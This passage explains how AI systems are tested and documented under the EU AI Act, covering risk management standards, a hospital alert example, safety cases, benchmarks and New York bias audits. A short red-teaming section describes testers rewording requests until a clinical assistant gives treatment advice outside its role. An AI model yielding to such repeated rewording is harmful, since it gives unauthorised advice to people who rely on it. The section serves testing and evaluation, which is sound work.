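- *2 August 2028* for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

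The text released by the Council of the European Union (2026) records Parliament's position on the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026, which therefore cannot be right. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, reports that Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

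Some systems will be exempt from the new duties for longer. The European Parliament and Council explain that if the CV company lawfully sells at least one copy of its software before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without further obligations until it significantly changes the design.

### Tracing the CV software through the Act

The company begins with *risk management*, which continues as long as the software is in use. Its staff identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the intended use and from likely misuse. For this product, the most obvious risk is unlawful discrimination against applicants. The staff choose measures to reduce the risk and test whether the measures work. Article 9 of the Act requires them to test before release, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The Act does not supply the thresholds, and a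 standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is still in draft.

The *data governance* rules require the company to document where its data came from, how people labelled it and what gaps it has. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A record of past hiring decisions could fall short if it mostly reflects the preferences of former recruiters.

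To check for bias by ethnicity or disability, the company may need sensitive personal data that EU law normally restricts. The EU AI Act allows the company to use this data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The company records the results in the *technical documentation*, a file it completes before release and then keeps up to date. The file also describes the design, the data, the risk management and later changes. Annex IV of the Act requires it to include test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", so an inspector can ask whoever signed a report why the test used a particular set of applications. The company also gives customers the main accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

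The software must also create *logs*, which are automatic records of events during use. These might show which version ranked an application and whether a recruiter overruled the ranking. The company and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 17 requires a *quality management system* that ties these tasks together. The company must document which tests it will run before, during and after development, how often, and which managers and staff are responsible. The European Parliament and Council have extended a simplified procedure, previously open only to the smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized enterprises.

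The provider then carries out a *conformity assessment* to show that it has met the requirements. For recruitment software, the Act prescribes internal control, so the company assesses itself. It checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems. It also confirms that how it designed the software and how it plans to monitor it match the documentation.

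A company representative then signs the EU declaration of conformity, giving their name and function, and the company takes legal responsibility for compliance. It adds the CE marking, registers the software in an EU database and keeps the documentation for ten years.

After release, the company carries out *post-market monitoring* under a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was originally supposed to impose a template for this plan, but the European Parliament and Council now require it to publish guidance and a voluntary template instead, by 2 September 2027. Unlawful discrimination caused by the software may count as a serious incident, which the company must report to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it.

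The table follows the main results from the test to the inspector. The market surveillance authority is the national body that enforces the Act.

| Test or check | Document | Who signs | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of accuracy, robustness and measures to reduce risk | Test reports in the technical documentation | The people responsible for the tests | Market surveillance authority |
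| Checks for bias and gaps in the data | Data section of the technical documentation | Whoever the company's procedures name; the people responsible sign any test report | Market surveillance authority, which may also examine the datasets |
| Main accuracy figures | Instructions for use | No signature required | Employers and the public |
| Internal conformity assessment | EU declaration of conformity | A named representative of the company | Market surveillance authority and the public |
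| Performance and incidents in use | Logs, monitoring records, incident reports | Whoever the company's procedures name | Market surveillance authority |

The market surveillance authority can demand the technical documentation and full access to the training, validation and test data. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents, but the European Parliament and Council now require them to send their requests through the market surveillance authority. If the company belonged to the same group as the developer of the general-purpose model behind its software, the Commission's AI Office would usually take the authority's place.

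A rejected applicant has much less access. The EU database contains the declaration and the instructions for use, so the applicant could look up the company's claimed accuracy but not read the test reports behind it. Nobody outside the company has to look at those reports before recruitment software goes on sale.

### When an outside body takes part

Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, can require assessment by an outside body, as the European Parliament and Council confirm. The provider of a biometric system can choose internal control if it has fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess conformity. The presentation by Naderi and colleagues wrongly states at one point that every provider or deployer of a high-risk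 system will need a third-party assessment.

AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in that product's law. For many medical devices, this involves a notified body, which checks the AI requirements as part of the same assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers rely on official standards instead of a notified body, and the European Parliament and Council state that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI to a product.

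A notified body can go further than an auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001. It reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can ask for more evidence or tests. Naderi and colleagues point out that a notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests has to carry out adequate tests itself. A medical device maker with excellent procedures could therefore still fail the assessment because its model performed badly in the notified body's tests.

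There may be too few such bodies. As a stopgap, the European Parliament and Council let bodies already approved under certain product laws assess high-risk AI, subject to conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin. The bodies can apply for approval under the AI Act at any time, but manufacturers will need enough of them to have done so.

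### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

The Act sets requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Authorities can still find a breach despite this "presumption of conformity".

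In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then a second, August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The first standard was EN 18286, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in technology policy, gives 12 July 2026 as the date of its adoption and 14 October 2026 as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard.

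EN 18286 is for organisations in any sector, mainly those that supply high-risk AI systems, according to the abstract of the final text reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The standard covers the quality management system in Article 17, not the accuracy of a model, so its legal effect is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests in saying that it "changes everything".

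The standard's structure shows how testing fits into the rest of a provider's work. In the public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), one clause covers design, data, verification and validation, and product documentation. The next covers operation, suppliers, changes to the system, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and nonconformities. Naderi and colleagues call these two clauses the standard's product layer, alongside an organisational layer on leadership, planning and support. Some clause numbers differ between the draft and the final version, so a provider should not base its procedures on the draft.

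Suppose the CV company's monitoring shows that its software has started to rank older applicants lower than before. Staff record a nonconformity and propose to retrain the model on newer applications. Under change control, they work out which risks the new version could affect and repeat the relevant tests, and an authorized person approves the release. They also decide whether the change is large enough to need a new conformity assessment. Staff add the new test reports to the same technical documentation as the old ones, so an inspector can see what the company changed and why. Without change control, the company might release the retrained model based on tests of the old one.

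ISO/IEC 42001 would not guarantee this for every product. Naderi and colleagues note that its verification and validation requirements apply to the organisation's processes, and that a company can choose among the controls. EN 18286, by contrast, requires evidence for each AI system. Naderi and colleagues also find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that matches the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully align with the Act. A company certified against ISO/IEC 42001 would still have much of the governance in place. BSI sells services for both standards, so it has an interest in telling clients that they need EN 18286 as well as ISO/IEC 42001.

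ISO's general vocabulary defines quality as how well something meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. EN 18286 instead defines it as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. This definition covers rejected applicants, even though they are not the company's customers. It also makes the standard less useful to providers with no high-risk systems. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could assess such a provider against about 47 per cent of the clauses as written, and another 37 per cent after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16 per cent would lose their meaning, and certified "quality" would mean almost nothing.

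For providers of high-risk systems, the larger gap was that the standards on risk management, data, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity were all still in development as of October 2026. A provider could therefore presume that its quality management system complied, but it had no harmonised standard for judging whether its model was accurate enough.

The people who write those standards will considerably influence how strict the Act is in practice. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

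## Testing as part of health and safety risk management

Safety engineers treat a test as evidence about a particular hazard. An accuracy score is little use to them until someone has worked out how the system could hurt people, because a score of 97 per cent does not show what happens in the other 3 per cent of cases.

The AI Act comes close to this view. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test high-risk systems to find the most suitable measures for managing risk, and to check that the systems perform consistently and meet the Act's other requirements.

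In a fictional example of this approach, hospital software reads patients' pulse, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen level, and alerts a nurse when a patient seems to be deteriorating. The wards currently use a paper chart for this, which misses about 5 per cent of deteriorating patients. The software's maker wants it to replace the chart, so the maker decides that it must miss fewer than 5 per cent.

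### The draft standard and its medical origins

The draft European standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), gives providers a procedure for the risk management that the AI Act requires. The drafters finished a first version in December 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). National standards bodies then asked the public for comments. Greece's consultation ran from 7 May to 30 June 2026, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and Germany's ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

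The text of prEN 18228 could still change. ETUC reports that when the same committee put its quality management standard to a similar consultation, too few national members voted for it and readers sent in 1,288 comments. But a draft that does well at this stage may change very little. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee can then skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. A fault that readers report in prEN 18228 could therefore remain in the first edition.

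Much of the draft comes from ISO 14971, *Medical devices* (2019), the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The standard's scope is almost the same as the draft's, with "medical device" where the draft has "AI system". Both documents require the maker to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but neither specifies an acceptable level. The draft's main addition is to cover risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

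Neither document deals with risks to the maker's own business. *Standardization of AI* (2025), a position paper from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety, notes that ISO 31000, a general standard for managing an organisation's risks, allows a company to take a risk in the hope of gain. But a patient who gets no alert bears the harm and has nothing to gain. KAN therefore wanted AI risk management to follow the practice for machinery, which starts from the people a product could injure.

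### Purpose, misuse and hazards

The provider first defines the system's *intended purpose*, including the conditions in which people will use it. Under the draft, the purpose also depends on what the provider states in promotional material. If a brochure for the hospital alert showed it in use on a children's ward, the provider would struggle to defend a test that included only adults.

The next consideration is *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use that the maker did not intend but could predict. It can be deliberate or accidental. For example, nurses might silence the alert on a noisy night, or managers might cut the number of nurses because the software is now monitoring the patients.

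The provider then identifies hazards and traces how they could lead to harm. The draft's contents list distinguishes hazards, risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms. For the alert, one hazard is that the software fails to recognise a deteriorating patient. The risk scenario is the chain of events that follows, in which no alert sounds and the nurse takes this as a good sign. This leaves the patient in a hazardous situation, and harm occurs if treatment comes too late.

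Engineers have several methods for finding such chains. Failure mode and effects analysis, which SMACTR's auditors also use, starts with the parts of the system and works upwards. In the traditional version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first.

Multiplying the scores can mislead the team. Suppose a monitor sometimes stops sending data, and the team scores this 9 for severity, 3 for frequency and 4 for difficulty of detection. The product is 108. A duplicate alert with scores of 3, 9 and 5 gets 135, so this nuisance would rank above a failure that could kill someone. The car industry's joint handbook replaced the multiplication with a priority table in 2019, partly for this reason.

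Failure analysis also tends to consider one failure at a time, and people can come to harm when no part has failed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to deal with this. It has four steps:

1. The team decides which losses it wants to prevent, such as a patient's death, and which hazards could cause them.
2. It draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. Here, the software alerts the nurse, the nurse treats the patient or calls for help, and new readings go back to the software.
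3. For each control action, it asks when the action would be unsafe. An alert might be missing, unnecessary, late, or over too soon.
4. It looks for scenarios that could produce each unsafe action.

In the fourth step, the team might notice that nurses who trust the software could start measuring blood pressure less often. The software would then have fewer readings and miss more patients, even though the model, the monitors and the nurses were all working as expected. A test on old records would not reveal this, because nurses took those readings before the software was introduced.

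STPA takes longer than working through a list of parts, and its results depend on how well the diagram matches the ward. Failure analysis is still better for finding out what happens when a particular sensor breaks, so a careful team would use both.

### Estimating the risk and setting a limit

To estimate a risk, the provider needs the probability of harm. This is usually lower than the probability of an error, because other people and equipment may prevent the harm.

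Suppose 1,000 patients deteriorate in the hospital each year. If the software misses 3 per cent of them, 30 patients get no alert. If nurses on their usual rounds notice four out of five of these patients in time, the other six are treated late. The accuracy test doesn't measure the four-out-of-five figure, which is the weakest in this estimate because nurses may check patients less often once they have the alerts.

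The provider compares its estimate with its *risk acceptability criteria*. The draft makes management responsible for the policy for setting these criteria, and has separate procedures for individual risks and for the overall risk that remains. Its definition of acceptable risk, which appears in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, refers to what people accept "based on the current values of society", but the provider has to decide what those values imply for its product.

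The law limits this freedom. According to ISO's European annex on medical devices, EU law requires makers to reduce risks "as far as possible", or uses similar wording, whatever criteria they choose. The AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. A maker that could easily halve the number of patients its software misses therefore can't refuse to do so simply because the software already meets its 5 per cent limit.

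The hospital alert's limit at least has a clear basis in the performance of the chart the software would replace. An auditor could ask for the evidence that the chart misses 5 per cent, and ask whether a better alternative already exists. Under the draft, providers should take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which means accepted good practice and not the latest experimental research.

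### How many patients the test needs

The draft's clause on testing has sections on the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The written test plan states the aims, methods and schedule. The provider keeps it in the *risk management file*, which holds all the records that risk management produces.

The plan for the alert first has to define a miss. The maker might count a patient as missed if no alert sounded at least 30 minutes before a doctor would have wanted to intervene. The plan also needs a limit on false alerts, as the turbine blade test limited how much of a blade the software could mark.

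The team then decides how many deteriorating patients to include. Suppose the software's true miss rate is *p*. If the cases are independent, the probability that it misses none of *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants 95 per cent confidence, so it chooses *n* large enough that software with a miss rate right at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

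For a limit of 5 per cent, the result is 58.4, so the team needs 59 patients and no misses. For a limit of 1 per cent, it needs 299 patients and no misses. Only patients who deteriorate count towards these totals, so if patients deteriorate in 2 per cent of admissions, the team would have to review the records of about 15,000 admissions to find 300 cases.

A test of 59 patients is cheap, but many good systems would fail it. Software that misses only 1 per cent of patients would miss at least one of the 59, and so fail, about 45 per cent of the time. The team therefore chooses a test of 300 patients, so that it can allow a few misses.

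The software misses nine of the 300, or 3 per cent. It fails the criterion, which allows at most eight misses, even though 3 per cent is below the 5 per cent limit. Software with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would miss nine or fewer out of 300 about 6.5 per cent of the time, and the team had agreed to accept a chance of no more than 5 per cent. The results are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5.2 per cent.

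The plan should set the number of patients in advance, and a second attempt should use new patients. If a team can keep adding patients until the result is good enough, a bad system gets several chances to pass. For example, after nine misses in 300 patients, the team might add another 11 and hope for no more misses, because nine misses would pass in a test of 311.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires thresholds but does not specify a level of confidence for them, so the Act does not settle how to treat such a result. With the same results, one maker could pass by comparing the observed 3 per cent with its limit, while another could fail by using the upper end of the range. An auditor should therefore check which figure the criterion applies to.

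The calculation also assumes that the test patients resemble those the software will encounter. If all 300 came from one hospital, the result might not apply to a hospital with older patients or different monitors. *Real-world conditions testing* can help check this. The draft defines it as temporary testing for the intended purpose in the intended setting, and notes that participants may need to give informed consent. The maker could run the software silently on a few wards, while nurses still use the chart, and compare its alerts with what happened to the patients.

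### Controls, residual risk and release

The team must now decide what to do about the missed patients. *Risk controls* have an order of preference, which the draft calls a hierarchy. Under ISO 14971, the maker first tries to make the design safer, then adds protective measures, and only then relies on warnings and training. Warnings come last because they work only if a busy person remembers them. The AI Act has a similar order.

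A safer design for the alert might include a fixed rule that triggers it at a dangerously low oxygen level, whatever the model predicts. A protective measure might be an alarm that sounds when a monitor stops sending data. The instructions could remind nurses that a patient may be unwell even when no alert has sounded.

Each control can create new risks. The fixed rule would produce more false alerts, and nurses might start to ignore them. The maker also has to test the new version, and it can't use the same 300 patients if it designed the rule around the nine that the software missed.

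The provider evaluates the *residual risk* for each hazard and then for the system as a whole, since several small risks can add up to a large one. The table shows what the risk file might contain after the first test.

| Item in the risk file | Entry for the hospital alert |
|---|---|
| Risk scenario | A patient deteriorates, no alert sounds, and the nurse relies on the silence |
| Criterion | A miss rate below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence |
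| Test result | 9 misses in 300 patients; the true rate could be as high as 5.2 per cent |
| Estimated harm | Late treatment for about six patients a year, or ten at the upper end |
| Controls | Fixed rule for low oxygen, alarm for lost data, training for nurses |
| Residual risk | Not yet shown to be acceptable without the paper chart |
| Decision | Do not release as a replacement; test the new version silently alongside the chart |

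The team plans to run the second test on 500 new patients, which would take about six months at this hospital. If the software still missed 3 per cent, the team would expect 15 misses, few enough to pass. But chance could produce more misses, and software with a true miss rate of 3 per cent would pass only about two times in three. A maker in a hurry to release therefore has a good reason to improve the software first.

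Under the draft, the provider collects information from use after release, reviews it and acts on it. This period includes decommissioning. The hospital would need to record patients who deteriorated without an alert, because a log of alerts would omit them.

### Safety cases and AMLAS

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It explains why the records in a risk file add up to a safe system, which a file can fail to do even if it contains hundreds of them. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In England, the health service's standards require both the makers of health software and the organisations that use it to write a safety case.

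The main claim for the alert might be that adult wards can replace the paper chart without more patients getting late treatment. The team would divide this into smaller claims:

- The software recognises deteriorating patients in time.
- The alert reaches a nurse who can respond.
- Staff notice when the software stops working, and go back to the chart.

The 300-patient test supports only the first claim. If the software raised an alert for 97 per cent of patients but nurses responded in time to only 90 per cent of those alerts, about 13 per cent of patients would not get a timely response to an alert. A safety case makes it easy to see that the second claim lacks evidence.

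Writers of safety cases can fall into the habit of collecting evidence for a conclusion they already believe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and missed dangers they should have found. An auditor should therefore look for evidence against the main claim, and ask whose job it was to find it.

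Researchers at the University of York adapted safety cases to machine learning in a method called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a part of the argument:

1. *Scoping* establishes what the model does in the larger system and which safety requirements apply to it.
2. *Safety requirements* turn those into measurable targets for the model, such as the 5 per cent limit and the range of patients for whom it must hold.
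3. *Data management* shows that the data is suitable, and keeps the data for final verification separate from the data the developers use.
4. *Model learning* records how the developers built the model and why they chose its design.
5. *Model verification* tests whether the model meets the requirements.
6. *Model deployment* checks that the model still works as part of the whole system, and that the system can cope when the model is wrong.

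AMLAS connects a danger to a patient with the choice of training data, which general hazard analysis does not do. If the hospital's requirements cover patients over 80, for example, the team has to show that the data includes enough of them. But AMLAS starts from safety requirements that others have already worked out. If the earlier analysis left out the risk that nurses would take fewer readings, a team using AMLAS could produce a convincing argument about the wrong set of dangers.

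The method also suits some models better than others. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that existing work of this kind mostly deals with models that classify or perceive things, and offers limited guidance for conversational language models. Zhou describes six kinds of risk for these models, each with its own tests: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, breaches of privacy or security, bias, instability when something changes, and deliberate misuse.

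One of Zhou's examples is an assistant that helps staff configure software for clinical research. A user might ask it which treatment to choose. Even a medically correct answer could break the rules, because treatment advice is outside the assistant's role. An ordinary accuracy test would pass that answer, but a test for the hazard of out-of-scope advice would fail it.

### The employer's own duty

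The maker's risk file mainly covers risks to patients, but the alert also changes nurses' work. Constant alarms could exhaust them, and managers could use the software's records to rank them by how quickly they respond. Dealing with these hazards is largely the hospital's job. KAN explains that EU law treats product safety and worker safety separately. Product rules are the same throughout the EU and apply mainly to manufacturers. Workplace rules apply to employers, and countries can exceed the minimum requirements set by the EU.

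The main EU law on workplace safety, a 1989 directive, requires employers to assess the risks to their workers. They must avoid risks where they can, tackle the rest at the source, and adapt work to the people who do it. They must also consult workers or their representatives. The hospital therefore can't just use the maker's documents as its own assessment, since the maker doesn't know how many nurses work at night or how many other alarms they have to answer.

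ISO 45001, the international standard for managing health and safety at work, turns these duties into a management system. An organisation can adopt it voluntarily and seek certification. It has its own hierarchy of controls:

1. Eliminate the hazard.
2. Replace it with something less dangerous.
3. Use engineering controls or reorganise the work.
4. Use administrative controls, such as training.
5. Provide personal protective equipment.

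To prevent exhaustion from alarms, the hospital might remove part of the hazard by combining the new alert with an existing one before it considers teaching nurses to cope with stress. ISO 45001 also requires organisations to manage the risks of planned changes, so the hospital should assess the software before the first ward switches it on. Organisations can be certified to ISO 45001, as they can to ISO/IEC 42001, for how they manage their work, but neither standard sets a pass mark for a particular tool.

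Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies existing law to AI. It expects employers to assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable", including by protecting against cyberattacks. An employer may stop adding precautions when the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. At an English hospital, HSE would focus mostly on the nurses, because a separate regulator, the Care Quality Commission, leads on the safety of patients' care. An inspector from either body might therefore see the alert's effects on nurses or on patients, but not both.

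The EU's agency for workplace safety, EU-OSHA, provides research and guidance but does not inspect workplaces. Its 2023–2025 campaign on digital work covered the use of AI to manage workers. The agency warns that such systems can speed up work, reduce workers' control over it and subject them to constant monitoring. It advises employers to involve workers from the design stage and to keep humans in charge of decisions. Testing only how accurately such a system ranks nurses would miss these harms, because even a perfectly accurate ranking could cause stress.

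KAN wants the AI Act's standards to address users of AI systems only where the Act does, and to leave most duties of employers to workplace law. This division could leave some hazards covered by neither set of rules. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* raises a similar concern about the deal to amend the AI Act, which moves AI in machinery towards the separate rules for machines. The campaign group argues that those rules may cover physical injury but were not written for the full range of risks from AI, which can also affect the pace of work and how managers assign tasks.

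Some problems require the maker and the hospital to cooperate. KAN wants a product to switch to a safe state if the risk during operation becomes too high. For a robot arm, this may mean stopping, but an alert that stops without warning is dangerous because nurses could take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The maker has to build in a visible warning, and the hospital has to keep paper charts on the ward and staff who can still use them.

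### Harms that are hard to quantify

Risk management is harder to apply to fundamental rights than to health and safety. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) argue that the main difficulties of regulating AI by risk arise because the risks concern fundamental rights and the basic values of society. Engineers can count late treatments but have no obvious unit for measuring a loss of privacy or dignity.

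Some of these harms can be partly measured. Sensors that measure oxygen through the skin can read too high on people with darker skin, so the alert might miss more of these patients. If they make up 30 of the 300 patients in the test, their true miss rate could be as high as 9.5 per cent even if the software missed none of them. The maker would need at least 59 such patients, with no misses, to show that the rate for this group is below 5 per cent. A good overall result therefore offers little protection against discrimination.

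A larger sample would help the maker estimate the gap between groups, but it would not determine how large a gap is acceptable. For other rights, a sample may not help. If the software records how long each nurse takes to respond, managers have information about every nurse every day. The probability of intrusion is 100 per cent, and the dispute is about how serious it is.

The draft deals with this by changing the definition of harm. In the text from iTeh Standards, harm includes "interference" with a fundamental right, even if the person suffers no loss and never finds out. One example is reading someone's personal information without consent. The draft also notes that severity does not have to be a number, so a provider can describe an interference in words.

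It then distinguishes absolute rights from qualified ones. Nobody may limit an absolute right, so a provider can't justify violating one by pointing to a benefit. The law permits interference with a qualified right, but under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. For the response times, the maker would ask whether the hospital needs records of individual nurses or whether the average for a ward would be enough. Asking this could lead to a better design without anyone putting a price on privacy.

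An annex gives more guidance. According to DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), it covers topics including who has a legal duty to respect a right, how far the right's protection extends, how to set acceptability criteria for interferences, and how to assess the extent of an interference. But the annex is informative, so providers do not have to follow it.

Researchers disagree about what such an assessment should measure. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) contrasts an indirect approach, in which the assessor estimates the risk that a system will breach a legal obligation, with a direct approach, in which the assessor considers the effect on the right itself. The paper argues that the direct approach is also possible. The draft has elements of both, because it counts any interference with a right as a harm but uses the law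 to determine which interferences are permissible.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites an analysis by the Commission's researchers, who found that no other EU product standards of this kind include fundamental rights, and that including them creates new difficulties for the bodies that assess conformity. An engineer who can check the arithmetic of the 300-patient test may have no training in judging whether a hospital's monitoring of its staff is proportionate.

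The provider therefore still has to make most of these judgements. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that the Act's own criteria are often so abstract that the provider or deployer also has to assess part of the concrete risk. This is awkward when the provider profits from the system and other people's rights are at stake.

The draft's safeguard is consultation, which it defines as seeking views before making a decision. It suggests involving the people affected, and its definitions recognise representatives such as campaign groups and legal advisers. The definition of consultation comes from ISO 45001, which uses a stronger term, "participation", for involving workers in the decision itself. If the nurses were only consulted, they could object to having their response times recorded, and the maker could listen and still keep the feature, unless the law forbids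 it.

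## The case for narrow tests

A narrow test measures one property of a model or its outputs at one time. Anyone who can send inputs to a product and record the outputs can run one, often without the company's records or consent. Internal audits, certificates and risk files all depend on those records, and usually on the company's consent.

A narrow test produces a number that other people can check by running the same inputs through the same version of the system and scoring them the same way. Interviews are harder to repeat, and several of the experts who reviewed Kim and colleagues' framework worried that assessors would reach inconsistent judgements. A test can also score competing products on one scale, which helps buyers choose between them. Writing good test questions takes skilled work, but running them again on next month's version usually takes little effort.

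### Capability benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of school math word problems, and a model scores a point when its answer exactly matches the correct one. To run a benchmark, a tester only needs to be able to send the model questions.

The score shows what share of these questions this version of the model answered correctly under these conditions. The tester can also use it to rank models that took the same test. But people usually want to conclude something broader, such as that a model is good at mathematical reasoning. For that, the benchmark needs *construct validity*, which means that its scores are good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure.

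Many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they claim to. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53 per cent of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The choice of questions can also distort a score. If a benchmark borrows from an exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have picked easy numbers, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model does arithmetic with harder ones.

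Just 16 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so another system's two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Using several benchmarks together is a partial remedy. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should also score above average on the other. Scores on these benchmarks should correlate less with scores on benchmarks of unrelated abilities. Researchers can check this with a latent factor model, which treats each score as a mixture of a few hidden abilities and some error. If the pattern holds, they have better grounds for talking about a general ability than a single score would give them.

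### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testing, which SMACTR's auditors also use, is often called red-teaming. Testers record which failures they can provoke, how much effort it takes and what share of their attempts succeed. They can start with an ordinary user account, but testers who can examine the model's parameters can search more thoroughly. A red team testing Zhou's assistant for clinical research staff might keep rewording a request for treatment advice until the assistant gave some.

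One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, and the developer can often reproduce it. Unsuccessful attacks prove much less. In the hospital example, 299 patients without a miss would have supported a claim about similar future patients. But 299 unsuccessful attacks would not support the same kind of claim about future attackers, because attackers can choose their inputs and keep changing them until something works.

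Testers can also save their attacks and repeat them on later versions. If 12 out of 200 worked on the old version and only 3 work on the new one, the developer has fixed something. But the new model may have learned to refuse only those wordings, so testers also need to write new attacks.

### Bias audits and New York's Local Law 144

A bias audit compares a system's results for different groups of people. The auditor needs the outputs and a record of each person's group. For hiring tools, employers and vendors usually hold this data, so a bias audit tends to require more cooperation than a benchmark.

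New York City made such audits compulsory with Local Law 144 of 2021. Employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, by an auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation for tools that select candidates:

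selection rate = number selected ÷ number who applied

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 28 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.28, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. The first group has the highest selection rate, so its ratio is 1.00.

The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The data must come from real use of the tool, unless there is too little of it for a statistically significant audit. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must justify doing so. The employer then publishes a summary on its website, including the ratios, the selection rates and the number of applicants in each group.

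When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large gap. If 50 men score 90 and 50 score 20, while 50 women score 60 and 50 score 50, the median is 55, half of each group scores above it, and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. Yet an employer that interviews the top 50 applicants will interview only men. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI audits, warned the city about a weakness of this kind in a comment published on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

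### What a ratio of 0.70 leaves out

US federal guidelines on hiring generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's rule refers to these guidelines for its method but sets no minimum ratio. An employer could therefore publish the 0.70 ratio and still meet the audit requirement, although other laws against discrimination would apply.

The figure is also uncertain. With 100 applicants in each group, the results are compatible with a true ratio from about 0.47 to 1.04. With 1,000 in each group and the same selection rates, the range would narrow to about 0.62 to 0.79. The rule does not require auditors to report such a range, even though some groups are tiny. One of the rule's examples includes 17 Native American and Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected seven, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

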